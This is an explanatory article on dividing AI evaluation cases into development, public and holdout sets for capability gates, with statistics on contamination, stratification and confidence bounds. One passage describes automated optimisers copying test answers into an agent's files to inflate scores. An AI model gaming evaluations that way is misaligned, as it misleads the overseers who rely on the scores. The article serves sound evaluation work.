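# How capability gates divide their test cases: development, public and holdout sets

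## What a capability gate is and why its cases are divided

A capability gate is a rule, fixed in advance, that turns a test result into a decision about an AI system. The system may be a language model or an agent, which is a model that works through a task in many steps using tools. The score may determine whether a new version replaces the old one or goes back to its developers, or whether a company releases a model or adds safeguards first. Some gates are part of automated loops that repeatedly rewrite an agent's instructions. Others apply only when a company is about to release a new model.

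The test behind a gate consists of cases, each of which is a test item together with its scoring rule, such as a question with its answer, a coding task with its checks, or a simulated environment in which an agent has to reach a goal. Careful evaluators divide their cases into a development set, a public set and a holdout set. Developers may study and tune against the development set as often as they like. Evaluators publish the public set, and they keep the holdout set out of both development and publication so that they can use it to make or check the gate's decision. They do this because the score should indicate how the system will do on cases nobody has tried, and each time developers use a case to improve the system, that case becomes less representative of untried ones.

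### One gate, from case pool to decision

A hypothetical company sells a coding agent. Its test team writes 600 cases, each a small program with a known bug and a script that checks whether the bug is gone. The team randomly assigns 360 cases to the development set, 60 to the public set and 180 to the holdout set, which it stores on a machine that the agent's engineers cannot access. Before anyone proposes a change to the agent, the team writes down its rule for accepting one. A new version replaces the current one if it solves at least nine more holdout cases (5 percentage points) and fails no more than four that the current version solves.

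The current version solves 55% of the cases in each set. For a month, the engineers read the agent's failed attempts on the development set, rewrite its instructions and run the cases again. After about 40 rounds, the agent solves 252 of the 360 development cases, or 70%. The test team then runs the new version once on the holdout set, where it solves 110 of 180 cases, or about 61%. It solves 14 cases that the old version failed, and fails three that the old version solved. The new version meets both conditions, so the company releases it. The company also publishes the 60 public cases and their scripts on its website, so that customers can see what a case looks like and rerun the test.

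The agent's score rose 15 points on the development set but only 6 on the holdout, even though nobody cheated. Part of the month's work made the agent better at handling bugs in general, and part only suited the 360 programs the engineers were working with. The company could not have distinguished these effects from the development score alone, and a version with no general improvement might have scored just as well.

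### What each set is for, and who may see it

Developers use the development set to learn from failures, so they need to see all of its cases and answers, as well as the agent's attempts. Automated optimisers use it in the same way, and may copy the answers outright. In *HarnessEvolve* (2026), one agent rewrites the instructions and code around another, and a separate agent checks each edit for failed questions copied into the files with their correct answers. It rejects edits above a set leakage score. Copying the answers is about the easiest way to raise a score on visible cases, and human engineers do a milder version of it whenever they add an instruction that helps with exactly one case.

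A public set lets people outside the project judge whether a test measures the capability it is named for and reproduce a score. It can also be practice material. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the 400 public training tasks of ARC-AGI-2, a test made of visual puzzles, are meant to demonstrate the format and expose test-takers to the basic concepts that the puzzles require. But anyone can train on published cases, deliberately or by collecting text from the web, so evaluators have to assume that somebody has.

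The holdout supports the decision, so as few people as possible should see it. A sealed set is a strict form of holdout that is hidden from everyone who builds the system, with every use limited and recorded. Complete secrecy is hard to keep with commercial models, because the evaluator has to send the questions to the company that runs the model. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, contrast this with school exams, where pupils remember few of the questions afterwards, because each request to a model sends the full text of a case to a machine that can store it.

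The ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit behind ARC-AGI, designed its sets to address this difficulty. ARC-AGI is used for a leaderboard rather than a gate, but its tasks are divided in the same way. ARC Prize publishes one set for research and development. It uses a second set to test commercial models, under agreements that the providers retain no data, and calls this set "semi-private" because it acknowledges that some leakage may occur over time. It uses a third, private set to decide its competition and shares it with only a small number of trusted parties. Donors get no privileged access to either hidden set, and the foundation warns providers not to treat its evaluations as a development tool. Stanford AIMS Lab's *ARC-AGI-3* lists 25 public, 55 semi-private and 55 fully private environments in the current version. ARC Prize releases results for individual environments only for the public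 25, and it does not regard scores on those as a valid measure of progress because developers can tune systems against them.

The names of these sets vary, and "validation set" is the most likely to mislead. In textbook machine learning, the builder fits a model on a training set, compares versions on a validation set and measures the chosen version on a test set. If engineers can consult the validation set at will, it serves as a development set. In research on self-improving agents, however, the gate's decisions are often based on the validation set. *SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) studies gates that score each proposed edit on a held-out validation set, while a test set stays hidden throughout the optimisation. *HarnessEvolve* likewise uses validation cases to pick the best version and test cases to report its final accuracy. Both sets are holdouts in these papers, with the validation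 set used to make decisions and the test set used to check afterwards whether those decisions were good.

If a single set has to do all three jobs, each job spoils the others. Publication puts the cases within reach of training data. Developers who study the failures fit the system to those cases, and the gate then measures the fit along with the ability. The resulting score can mislead in three ways:

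- Contamination is the presence of test cases, answers or close copies in a model's training data, which allows the model to recall an answer that it could not have worked out.
- Selection bias, or the winner's curse, is the upward error in the score of a candidate that someone chose because it scored best; Hardt (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, illustrates the underlying problem with a cartoon in which a test of enough colours of jelly bean eventually turns up one that correlates with acne.
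- Adaptive reuse means testing new candidates on a set whose earlier results helped to shape them, and a post on Google's Policy by the Numbers blog puts the start of the trouble at the moment when a team first changes its model in response to a holdout score.

Hiding the test cases mainly protects against contamination. It does little against selection bias or adaptive reuse, because both come from using the scores, and a developer can pick candidates that scored well by chance without seeing any of the cases.

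### Where the practice comes from

Machine learning researchers have long withheld data from the people whose work it will be used to judge. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) cites a 1959 precedent by Highleyman and then the Common Task Framework of the 1980s, in which DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department, released shared data to competing teams and scored their systems on data that none of them had seen. The agency wanted a basis for funding decisions. Splitting data into training and test sets later became the standard way to compare models. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, summarises the rule: researchers may do anything with the training set, and the results are ranked on the test set. The Netflix Prize and later Kaggle, a platform for data-science competitions, made these comparisons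 public contests. Kaggle's competitors test their entries repeatedly on a holdout that determines a public ranking, and the organisers use a separate test set once to determine the final ranking. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* compared the two rankings across more than a hundred competitions and, to its authors' surprise, found little substantial overfitting, so reuse does not always do much harm. But in the classic arrangement, as *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard* (2025) describes it, the builder trains a model from scratch on a given portion of the data. A large language model has already been trained on much of the internet before any evaluator splits the data, and the evaluator usually cannot find out what that training data included.

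### Three kinds of gate

A promotion gate keeps a change only if it improves the score. In the agent loops that Wang and colleagues examine, the current version and the candidate attempt the same $n$ cases. The candidate solves $w$ cases that the current version fails, and fails $\ell$ cases that the current version solves, so the average score moves by

$$\frac{w-\ell}{n}.$$

The usual rule accepts the candidate whenever this number is above zero. On 200 cases, a candidate that fixes 21 and breaks 20 gains half a percentage point and is accepted. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) describes a stricter promotion gate. It adopts a change only if the gain is verified, and the self-improving system cannot edit its criteria. The paper also reports a check of the rule on all 72 inputs that can reach it. This shows that the rule works as written, but not that the score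 fed into it is sound, which depends on the test cases.

A no-regression gate rejects a change that damages ability the system already has. Wang and colleagues make a good case that promotion gates need this addition. They found that, under the usual rule, an accepted edit broke between 2.5% (on ALFWorld) and 42.8% (on OfficeQA) of the cases already solved. Both are standard tests for agents. Their own gate counts a broken case at least as heavily as a fixed one, caps the share of solved cases that an edit may break, and requires statistical evidence that the wins outweigh the losses. With this gate, regressions fell in 19 of 20 combinations of model and test and stayed level in the other. That fall is partly built in, since the gate rejects edits that cause regressions. The final scores are better evidence. They were the highest in all 20 combinations, though Wang and colleagues were testing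 their own gate.

*Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (2026) presents a no-regression gate for agents that write their own tests. The agent can still use those tests for debugging, but good results on them are no longer enough for deployment. An outside audit compares the candidate with the current version, and the agent learns only whether the candidate passed.

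This kind of protection checks one change at a time. In *Regimes* (2026), an improvement loop measures accuracy on its holdout with a candidate change installed, removes only that change, and measures again. Every accepted change has therefore passed a comparison with the current system. But after many changes whose effects are each within the noise, the final system can still be no better than a version from the middle of the run.

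Software teams often keep a separate stock of cases for this purpose. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes capability evaluations, which should start with a low pass rate and give developers something to work towards, from regression evaluations, where the pass rate should be close to 100%. Once an agent passes most of a capability suite, the suite can "graduate" to become a regression suite. Its cases are then useful for detecting lost ability, but they are poor evidence of the agent's general ability because developers have spent months getting it to pass those specific cases.

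In a dangerous-capability gate, a high score triggers safeguards. The developer names an ability that would pose a severe risk, such as giving substantial help with building a biological weapon, and tests whether a model has it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compares the policies of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Most of these policies set capability thresholds and check evaluation results against them. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) adds an "alert threshold" to flag a model that may reach the critical level before the next full assessment. A model that reaches the alert threshold gets a closer analysis and a response plan. If the analysis finds that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, the plan may be only to adjust the alert threshold.

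Missing a capability can do much more harm than a false alarm, because the model is released without the safeguards it needs, while a false alarm requires some analysis and perhaps a delay.

| Gate | Decision rule | Costly error | Consequence of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promotion | Keep a change only if the score improves | Overstated ability | A useless or harmful change becomes the new version |
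| No-regression | Reject a change that damages ability | Overstated ability | Lost ability passes unnoticed |
| Dangerous-capability | Add safeguards if the score is high | Understated ability | A dangerous model goes out without safeguards |

Understating a capability is also the harder error to rule out, because a single success proves that a model can do something, while failures have several possible causes. The French AI safety centre CeSIA gives the example of GPT-4, which at first seemed unable to play the video game Minecraft but played it effectively once researchers had built suitable software around it, a kind of work evaluators call elicitation. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi argue in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* that current practice readily produces evidence that a model can do something, but rarely statistically rigorous evidence that it cannot.

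In *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, sorts the ways of gathering evidence for dangerous-capability gates into three types. A relative capability assessment compares a new model with one that has already been judged safe, mostly on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. If the new model scores consistently lower, the developer can usually stop there. A bottleneck assessment tests whether a model has a particular skill, such as guiding a novice through laboratory procedures, whose absence now keeps people from causing severe harm. Developers often compare the model's performance with that of experts in the field. A threat simulation assessment simulates a large part of an attack, with harmless substitutes for the dangerous steps. In one design, novices attempt the same sequence of steps with and without the model, and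 the difference in their success measures how much the model helped.

Dividing cases into development, public and holdout sets best suits relative and bottleneck assessments, because both rely largely on collections of test items. A threat simulation with human participants is expensive and yields few results, and the Frontier Model Forum doubts that developers can run one for every model. Its report describes a rough sequence that starts with the cheap relative assessment, and models that don't pass it move on to the more expensive assessments. According to the report, developers may send too many models on rather than too few, because missing a harmful capability is worse than doing some extra testing.

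Contamination can let a more capable model through a relative assessment, even though inflated scores usually err towards safeguards. Suppose the older, approved model saw the biology questions in training and scores 70%, but would have scored 55% on fresh questions. A new model that has never seen the questions, and would score 62% on either version, passes because it appears weaker than the approved model, although it is stronger.

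## How the cases are divided: strata, groups and duplicates

The coding company in the earlier example assigned its 600 cases to the three sets at random. That stopped anyone from choosing easy cases for the holdout, but it left the mix of cases in each set to chance. It could also have put two near-copies of one bug in different sets, so that engineers who fixed the first in the development set would have practised for the second.

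Careful evaluators usually start by defining the target distribution and labeling the cases. They then group cases with a common origin and remove near-duplicates. Finally, they assign a fixed share of each stratum (cases alike in topic, difficulty or source) to each of the development, public and holdout sets, and freeze the result.

### Target and labels

The target distribution is the mix of cases that the score should represent, such as the bugs that the company's customers report in a typical month. Evaluators who don't define it get a score for whatever mix they happened to collect. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, gives an example from SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 coding tasks from 12 Python repositories. Picking repositories with equal probability, whatever their size, lowered the average score by three to four points compared with the score on all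 500 tasks.

The right weights are sometimes a matter of judgement. *Self-Improvement Memory Enables Continual Recursive Self-Improvement* (Yu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) averages the scores from three tests of office work with equal weight, although their held-out parts contain 33, 110 and 240 tasks. One task from the smallest test therefore counts about seven times as much as one from the largest. Equal weighting is reasonable if the three kinds of work matter equally, but misleading otherwise.

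Evaluators then label each case. They usually know its topic and source from the start, but they need evidence, such as the results of earlier systems, to judge its difficulty. Qiu sorted the SWE-bench tasks into thirds by how often other systems had solved them. Differences between repositories accounted for about 3.4% of the variation in a typical system's results, but only 1.2% after an adjustment for difficulty, so much of the apparent repository effect came from difficulty. Evaluators who label their cases only after the split may find that the holdout is too easy and that they can correct it only by moving cases that developers have already seen into it.

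### Related cases and duplicates

Cases that share a template, a repository or a scenario often succeed or fail together, so evaluators group them and assign each group to a single set. They have to do this before they stratify. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) compares classifiers that judge whether a model's answer is harmful, using data in which 16 models answered every question. If the answers were split at random, a classifier could learn which questions tend to draw harmful answers and recognise those questions in the test. The researchers therefore assigned all answers to a question to the same set, and balanced harmful and safe answers within that constraint.

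*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) reports how much scores can be inflated when the same tasks appear on both sides of a split. The study trained detectors to spot attacks on agents and scored each by the probability that it rates a random attack as more suspicious than a random harmless record, so guessing scores 0.5. A detector that saw only metadata scored 0.898 on a random split, but 0.640 when no task appeared on both sides. About two thirds of its margin over guessing on the random split came from recognising tasks. The score of a detector that also saw the content fell by 0.10 instead of 0.26.

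A project can easily group its cases by the wrong unit. *The Holdout Is a One-Way Door* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes a project to recognise songs in live recordings. Each row of data paired two performances, and no pair appeared in both training and test data. But a performance could appear in the training data with one partner and in the test data with another. Meiklejohn concludes that the right unit depends on the claim being made. At a minimum, all copies of a performance must stay together. Broader claims require keeping whole shows together, because songs from one night share a venue, a sound mix and a crowd.

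Qiu made a similar mistake with GSM-Symbolic, a mathematics test that turns school questions into templates at up to three levels of difficulty. Qiu first split the questions within each level, so nearly every question in the smaller part had another version in the larger one. Redoing the split to keep all versions of a question together hardly changed Qiu's main predictions, which showed that this leak was mostly harmless.

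Grouping also affects how much a set of cases can tell evaluators. If each group contributes $m$ cases and $\rho$ is the share of the variation in results that lies between groups, the variance of the score grows by roughly

$$1+(m-1)\rho,$$

which statisticians call the design effect. For GSM-Symbolic, $\rho$ was about 0.74. With ten problems from each of ten templates, the factor is about 7.7, and the 100 problems are worth about 13 unrelated ones. When Qiu drew such samples repeatedly from the full pool, the score had a standard deviation of 9.2 points, against 2.7 points for 100 problems from 100 templates. That is an even larger difference than the formula predicts, partly because a sample of 100 templates uses up much of a small pool and so varies unusually little. SWE-bench tasks from one repository are far less alike. Even so, 40 tasks from two repositories were worth only about 26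 tasks chosen at random.

Duplicates are the extreme case of relatedness. In *Scoring, Not Learning* (2026), a study of product recognition, splitting the images by shuffled filename left 60.5% of test images with an exact copy in the training set. The model got 43.8% of those images right, and 28.7% of the rest. Copies can be much rarer in language tests. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026) audited TMMLU+, a multiple-choice test, and found 136 of its 20,160 test questions in another split. The audit ignored the order of the answer options, so a question with reordered options still counted as a copy.

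Near-duplicates are harder to find, and redrawing the split doesn't remove them. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) reports that about 35% of the test documents in a widely used collection have a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training set. For technical specifications the figure is 82%, because organisations repeatedly fill in the same templates. The validation set overlaps with the training set to the same extent, so any random split of that collection would probably have the same problem, and evaluators have to identify the pairs and remove them.

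They also have to decide how similar two cases must be to be grouped together. In the product study, the largest group had 131 images under a strict threshold and 617 under a looser one, because the method chained images together, linking the first to the third because both resembled the second. The strict threshold left up to 49 test images, or 0.9%, with a near-copy in training. That seems acceptable, since it kept the groups meaningful.

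If a program generates the cases, evaluators can prevent exact duplicates. *SelfImprove-Bench* (2026), which tests self-improving agents on games, generates its held-out tasks first and then rejects any new training task whose description matches an existing one.

### Drawing a share of every stratum

Suppose a pool has 300 cases, 30 of them hard, and the evaluators want a holdout of 60. A random draw contains six hard cases on average, with a standard deviation of about two, so drawing four or eight would not be unusual. If an agent solves 20% of the hard cases and 80% of the others, its expected score is 76% on a holdout with four hard cases and 72% on one with eight. A stratified draw always takes six hard cases and 54 others.

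The same idea makes the score more precise. Let $W_h$ be the share of stratum $h$ in the target distribution, $p_h$ the pass rate in that stratum and $n_h$ the number of its cases in the holdout. The overall score is the weighted average of the stratum pass rates, and its variance is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat p)=\sum_h W_h^2\,\frac{p_h(1-p_h)}{n_h}.$$

The formula treats the pool as much larger than the holdout. Evaluators who only want the score on a finite pool can multiply each term by $1-n_h/N_h$, where $N_h$ is the number of pool cases in that stratum.

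Take three strata of equal size with pass rates of 90, 60 and 10 percent, and a holdout of 90 cases. The overall pass rate is 53.3%. With a simple random draw, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.533\times0.467/90}$, or about 5.3 points. With 30 cases from each stratum, the variance is

$$\frac{1}{9}\left(\frac{0.09}{30}+\frac{0.24}{30}+\frac{0.09}{30}\right)\approx 0.00156,$$

which gives a standard error of about 3.9 points. A simple random draw would need 160 cases to be as precise.

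Stratifying makes the estimate more precise because fixing the number of cases per stratum removes the noise from differences between strata, leaving only the variation within each one. If all strata have the same pass rate, there is no gain. *Rank-Reliable Teacher-Guided Fitness Approximation for Expensive Evolutionary Optimization* (2026) proves that a proportional stratified sample is never less precise than a simple random sample of the same size, ignoring a small correction for finite pools, and that finer strata can't reduce its precision.

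In practice, some strata have too few cases. *Trace Evolution Bench* (2026) has 40 held-out tasks from nine families, and the pass rate of a family with eight tasks or fewer swings widely when one or two results change. One family supplies eight of the 80 development tasks but none of the held-out ones, so the benchmark cannot show whether agents improve at it. Small strata can also make the variance estimate misleading. *AMLworld-Compact* (2026) points out that the estimated variance is zero when all the sampled predictions in a stratum agree, even though predictions outside the sample may differ. For example, six failures on six hard cases would make the failure rate for all hard cases look certain.

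Sometimes evaluators give a stratum more than its share on purpose, usually because it is rare and they need to know about it separately. From the pool of 300, they might take 20 of the 30 hard cases and 40 of the 270 others. The standard error for the hard cases alone falls from about 16 points to 9. But the agent's raw score is now 60%, because a third of the holdout is hard. To recover the score for the target, evaluators weight each stratum by its real share:

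$$0.9\times 80\%+0.1\times 20\%=74\%.$$

The reweighted total is a little less precise than one from a proportional holdout, with a standard error of 5.8 points instead of 5.2. A gate threshold set for the reweighted score would give wrong decisions if applied to the raw score.

Another reason for uneven shares is to make the total as precise as possible. Neyman allocation takes cases from each stratum in proportion to its size multiplied by the standard deviation within it. In the three-stratum example this means 25, 40 and 25 cases, and it lowers the standard error by only about a tenth of a point. *ReLE* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese language models, first runs each model on 5% of every stratum to estimate these deviations, then allocates the remaining cases separately for each model. This saves computation on a leaderboard but suits a promotion gate less well, because the gate compares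 two versions on the same cases.

### Freezing the split

Evaluators then record the assignment, give it a version number and stop changing it. If the coding company drew a new holdout of 180 from its 600 cases after a month of work, its engineers would already have studied about 108 of them. New cases should go into a new version of the split, under the same strata. The recorded strata also help evaluators who later write a new holdout to the same specification.

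The division also applies to anything computed from the cases. Under Meiklejohn's rule, a derived file keeps the role of its source, so a threshold tuned on test recordings counts as exposed to the test set. After discovering the leaked pairs and a separate measurement fault, the project deleted 1,120 derived files. One integrity check had passed only because both values it compared came from the same contaminated calculation.

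A fixed rule makes a split easy to reproduce. *EMMA* (2026) sorts the tasks of one benchmark by domain and difficulty and assigns every fifth task in each cell to training, without using random numbers. The rule put 28 of 104 tasks into training, or 27% rather than 20%, presumably because it rounds up in every small cell. Other papers use a random draw with a published seed, often 42, as in *HarnessFlow* (2026), *Turbo Harness* (2026) and *Grow the Harness, Not the Context* (2026). A published seed does no harm with public benchmarks, but it would be a poor choice for a secret holdout, because anyone with the pool and the code could work out which cases to practise on.

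### Splits by family and by date

When cases are stratified by repository, each repository contributes cases to every set, and the holdout measures performance on new cases from familiar repositories. Grouping by repository instead puts all of a repository's cases in the same set, so the holdout measures performance on repositories that nobody tuned for. *Turbo Harness* stratifies SWE-bench Verified by repository and states that this is "not a held-out-repository evaluation".

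Other papers go further in keeping the sets alike. *EvoAgentBench* (2026) tests whether agents can reuse what they have learned, so it requires every test task to share an ability with some training task. This suits its question, but a high score is little evidence of how well an agent would handle unfamiliar work. *Grow the Harness, Not the Context* stratifies one of its benchmarks by the template behind each task, among other things. If this puts tasks from one template into every set, Qiu's results suggest that the holdout is much less independent than its size implies.

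*TRACTA* (2026), a test of reasoning about sequences of events, reports that each of its five families of simulated runs appears in every set and that 19 pairs of related runs are split between training and test data. The paper therefore claims only to test new runs from known families. It does not claim that related runs are independent or that its results measure performance on new families.

Holding out whole families supports a stronger claim but makes the estimate somewhat less precise, because there are usually few families. The strata also no longer match across the sets, so a lower score on the held-out families may mean that the system overfitted, or only that those families are harder.

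Cases can be split by the date they appeared. *AssayBench* (2026), a biology benchmark built from published gene-screening experiments, uses screens from before 2021 for training, those from 2021 for validation and later ones for testing. Language models have probably been trained on much of that literature, so *AssayBench* adds 19 screens from after September 2025. For a gate on a language model, the most important date is when the model's training data ends.

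Dates are an imperfect guide to what a model has seen. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that a model's developer may have private access to material before it is public, and that cases from a clean period stop being clean once evaluators publish them and later models train on them. A repository may also be years older than the bug report that becomes a test case. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) notes that evaluators can write new questions from old public evidence, and a model may have trained on that evidence even if nobody leaked the questions. The relevant date is therefore that of the underlying material. Because later cases may differ in topic and difficulty, a lower score on cases from after the cutoff doesn't prove that the model had memorised the earlier ones.

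### Two recent designs

Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes loops in which language models rewrite agents' instructions, mostly for contract review. Each loop first runs the agent on the whole suite, then makes a fixed split in which the holdout has the same ratio of passes to failures as the rest. The models that propose changes never see a held-out case, and the program that runs the loop reads only the overall holdout score. Stratifying by pass and fail gives both parts the same starting score, but it doesn't balance topics, and the labels describe only the first version of the agent.

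The largest suite had 100 cases, of which 19 were held out. After one round of optimisation, the score rose 11.1 points on the other 81 cases and 10.5 on the holdout. Wahi considers such similar rises unlikely to be a coincidence, and calls this the only result in the paper that supports a claim of generalisation. The evidence looks weaker when counted in whole cases, because the holdout gained only two, compared with nine in the larger part. A gain of one or three held-out cases would have meant a rise of 5.3 or 15.8 points, and Wahi says that rerunning an unchanged agent can shift the result by one case. If only two held-out cases changed, and each was equally likely to improve or get worse, both would improve by chance a quarter of the time.

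Wahi is more cautious about the other suites. Their holdouts have four to eight cases, so each case is worth 12 to 25 points, and Wahi treats the score as a warning rather than a measurement. Suites with fewer than 20 cases get no holdout. (The paper's appendix caps every holdout at eight cases, which is inconsistent with the 19-case holdout.) How many cases a decision needs is a separate calculation, but eight are too few to be informative, however the suite is split.

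In *AgentPolicyForge*, Shang, Du and colleagues (2026) built a dataset for guards, which are models that check an agent's proposed actions against rules such as a $500 limit on transfers. The actions take place in simulated scenarios, each with its own database and tools. Shang and colleagues used 698 scenarios to generate training data and a separate 254 for testing. Of the test scenarios, 187 come from groups that also occur in the training pool and form an in-distribution holdout, while the other 67 come from groups that don't and form an out-of-distribution holdout.

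Separate scenarios can still produce nearly identical cases, so the researchers also gave every record a key made of its policy, operation, decisive details and correct verdict. They put all records with the same key in the same set. They then compared the texts and found no test request word for word in the training data, although one policy clause appeared in both the test and training data.

After ten rounds of training, the guard let a violation through in 8.2% of the in-distribution attacks and 7.9% of the out-of-distribution ones. The guard may generalise well, or the new groups may not differ much from the old ones. Shang and colleagues formed the groups by removing the number at the end of each scenario's name, and they warn that different names don't guarantee different kinds of application. Both test sets also use the same ten policy families and the same templates. The result supports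 using the guard in new scenarios of this kind, but provides little evidence about new kinds of rule.

The scenario groups also matter for the error bars, since several test episodes come from the same scenario. Shang and colleagues compared two ways of training the guard and found a 2.6-point difference on the in-distribution attacks. When they resampled whole scenarios instead of single episodes, the 95% interval widened only slightly, from 1.3–4.1 points to 1.2–4.2.

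### Random splits without strata

Yu and colleagues divide each of their benchmarks in half at random, without regard to category, difficulty or source dataset. Some halves are small, with 33 tasks each for one coding test and 24 and 23 for an engineering test. A random split is fair on average, but evaluators split only once, and the halves they get may be unbalanced. If a pool of 66 cases had the three strata from the earlier example, the difference between the scores on two random halves would have a standard deviation of about 12 points. Stratifying would reduce that to about 9. This much noise makes a gap between development and holdout scores hard to interpret.

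Comparisons between methods are less affected, because Yu and colleagues run all their methods on the same tasks and an unusually hard holdout set lowers every method's score. But the size of an improvement still depends on how many fixable cases are in the holdout set. Repeating the optimisation doesn't solve this if every run uses the same split.

Stratifying would have taken little work. Yu and colleagues split the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 at random into sets of 44 and 45, while *Turbo Harness* splits what appears to be the same benchmark into sets of 45 and 44 and balances them by difficulty. Evaluators with an unbalanced holdout can still reweight its results by difficulty if they know how difficult the cases are. When Qiu did this with samples of 40 SWE-bench tasks, the standard deviation of the score fell from between 7 and 9 points to about 5.5.

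## How many cases a gate needs

A holdout is only a sample of the cases a system could meet. A different sample would have given a different score, even if nobody had used either one before. The size of this sampling error depends mostly on the number of cases, and a gate that doesn't allow for it will sometimes pass or reject a system by chance.

### The margin around a pass rate

Give each case a 1 if the system solves it and a 0 if it doesn't. If the true pass rate is $p$, a single result has a variance of $p(1-p)$. The variances of independent results add up, so the average of $n$ results has a variance of $p(1-p)/n$. The square root of that is the standard error:

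$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

Evaluators don't know the true rate, so they use the observed score to estimate the standard error. For a system that solves 70 of 100 cases, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.7\times0.3/100}$, or about 4.6 points. Scores from this many cases roughly follow a normal curve, where 95% of values lie within 1.96 standard errors of the centre. The margin is therefore about 9 points either way, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 61% to 79%. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases, and reducing it to 3 points takes about 900 cases in total. Stratifying the cases narrows the margin if pass rates differ between strata.

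The normal approximation is less accurate for small sets. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with known pass rates and counted how often the usual 95% interval contained the true rate. With 100 cases, it did 92.5% of the time. At a score of 0% or 100%, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which falsely implies certainty, as can also happen in small strata. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one, which contained the true rate about as often as their stated confidence level, even on small sets.

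All of this assumes that cases are independent. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) found that standard errors for Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, tripled after allowing for the shared passages. When Qiu drew 100 mathematics problems from ten templates, the ordinary 95% interval contained the true score in 51% of draws. The usual remedy is to resample whole groups of related cases, but a holdout with few groups gives a poor estimate of how much groups differ. For 40 coding tasks from two repositories, the interval from that method contained the true score only 53% of the time. Qiu raised this to about 95% by using other systems' published results to estimate how alike the tasks in a repository are, then widening the interval to match.

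### Gating on a bound

Suppose a company will release an agent only if it solves at least 65% of cases. A gate on the raw score would pass an agent with 70 correct out of 100, but it would also pass about half of all agents whose true rate is exactly 65%. A safer gate requires the lower confidence bound to reach 65%. Only overestimates matter here, so the 95% bound is one-sided and equals the score minus 1.645 standard errors. For this agent that is 62.5%, so it fails. A score of 70% on about 230 cases would pass.

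The right bound depends on which error is costly:

- A promotion gate should require the lower bound on the gain to be above zero.
- A no-regression gate should require the lower bound on the change to stay above the largest loss the company will accept, such as minus 2 points.
- A dangerous-capability gate should waive safeguards only if the upper bound on the model's success rate is below the threshold.

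Upper bounds can be surprisingly high. Suppose a model fails all 30 cases in a test of a dangerous skill. If its true success rate is $p$, the chance of 30 failures is $(1-p)^{30}$. The upper 95% bound is the rate at which this chance is 5%:

$$(1-p)^{30}=0.05,\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/30}\approx 0.095.$$

A model that succeeds 9.5% of the time would still fail every case in about one test out of 20. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, gives the rule of three as a shortcut: after no events in $n$ trials, the upper limit on the event rate is about $3/n$. It also recommends checking how thorough the methods for detecting harm were. For AI models, the equivalent check is how thorough the elicitation was, because the 9.5% applies only to the prompts and tools that the evaluators tried.

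Rare failures matter when an attacker can try thousands of times, but ruling them out takes far more cases. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), a model that produces harmful output once in 1,000 attempts has a 73% chance of producing none on the 313 prompts of StrongREJECT, a test of whether models refuse harmful requests. Getting that chance below 5% takes nearly 3,000 prompts.

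A small set also makes a cautious gate more likely to trigger unnecessary safeguards. Say a company adds safeguards unless the upper bound is below 20%. With 30 cases, a model can solve at most two without triggering them, because three successes already give an upper bound of 24%. A model whose true rate is 10%, half the threshold, would trigger safeguards in about 59% of tests. With 100 cases it could solve up to 13, and the false-alarm rate would fall to about 12%. Whatever the size of the set, using the upper bound limits the chance of omitting needed safeguards, the more dangerous error, to 5%.

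### Comparing two versions on the same cases

Promotion and no-regression gates usually compare a candidate with the incumbent, the version now in use. Suppose the incumbent solves 110 cases in a holdout of 200 and the candidate solves 120, a gain of 5 points. Each score has a standard error of about 3.5 points. If the two scores came from separate sets of cases, their difference would have a standard error of $\sqrt{3.5^2+3.5^2}$, or about 4.9 points. A candidate no better than the incumbent would then show a gain this large about 16% of the time, so the evidence of improvement would look weak.

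But both versions attempted the same cases. They both solved 106 and both failed 76. The candidate alone solved 14, and the incumbent alone solved 4. The 182 cases with matching results say nothing about which version is better, so the exact sign test sets them aside. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, use this test in a promotion gate. If the candidate is no better, its chance of winning each of the other 18 cases is at most one half. The one-sided p-value is the chance of at least 14 heads in 18 tosses of a fair coin:

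$$\frac{1}{2^{18}}\sum_{k=14}^{18}\binom{18}{k}=\frac{4048}{262144}\approx 0.015.$$

The gain now looks real, since its lower 95% bound is roughly 1.5 points. Pairing cuts the standard error of the gain from 4.9 points to 2.1 because both versions tend to fail the same hard cases, so differences in difficulty largely cancel out.

The usual rule in agent loops accepts any gain, so if two equally good versions differed on 18 cases, it would accept the candidate about 41% of the time. The coding company in the first example had a much stricter rule. The weakest result that passes is 13 wins against 4 losses, which has a p-value of about 0.025. The company's actual result, 14 wins against 3 losses, has a p-value of about 0.006. These figures are for a single decision, and a gate that makes many decisions has to divide its allowance for error among them.

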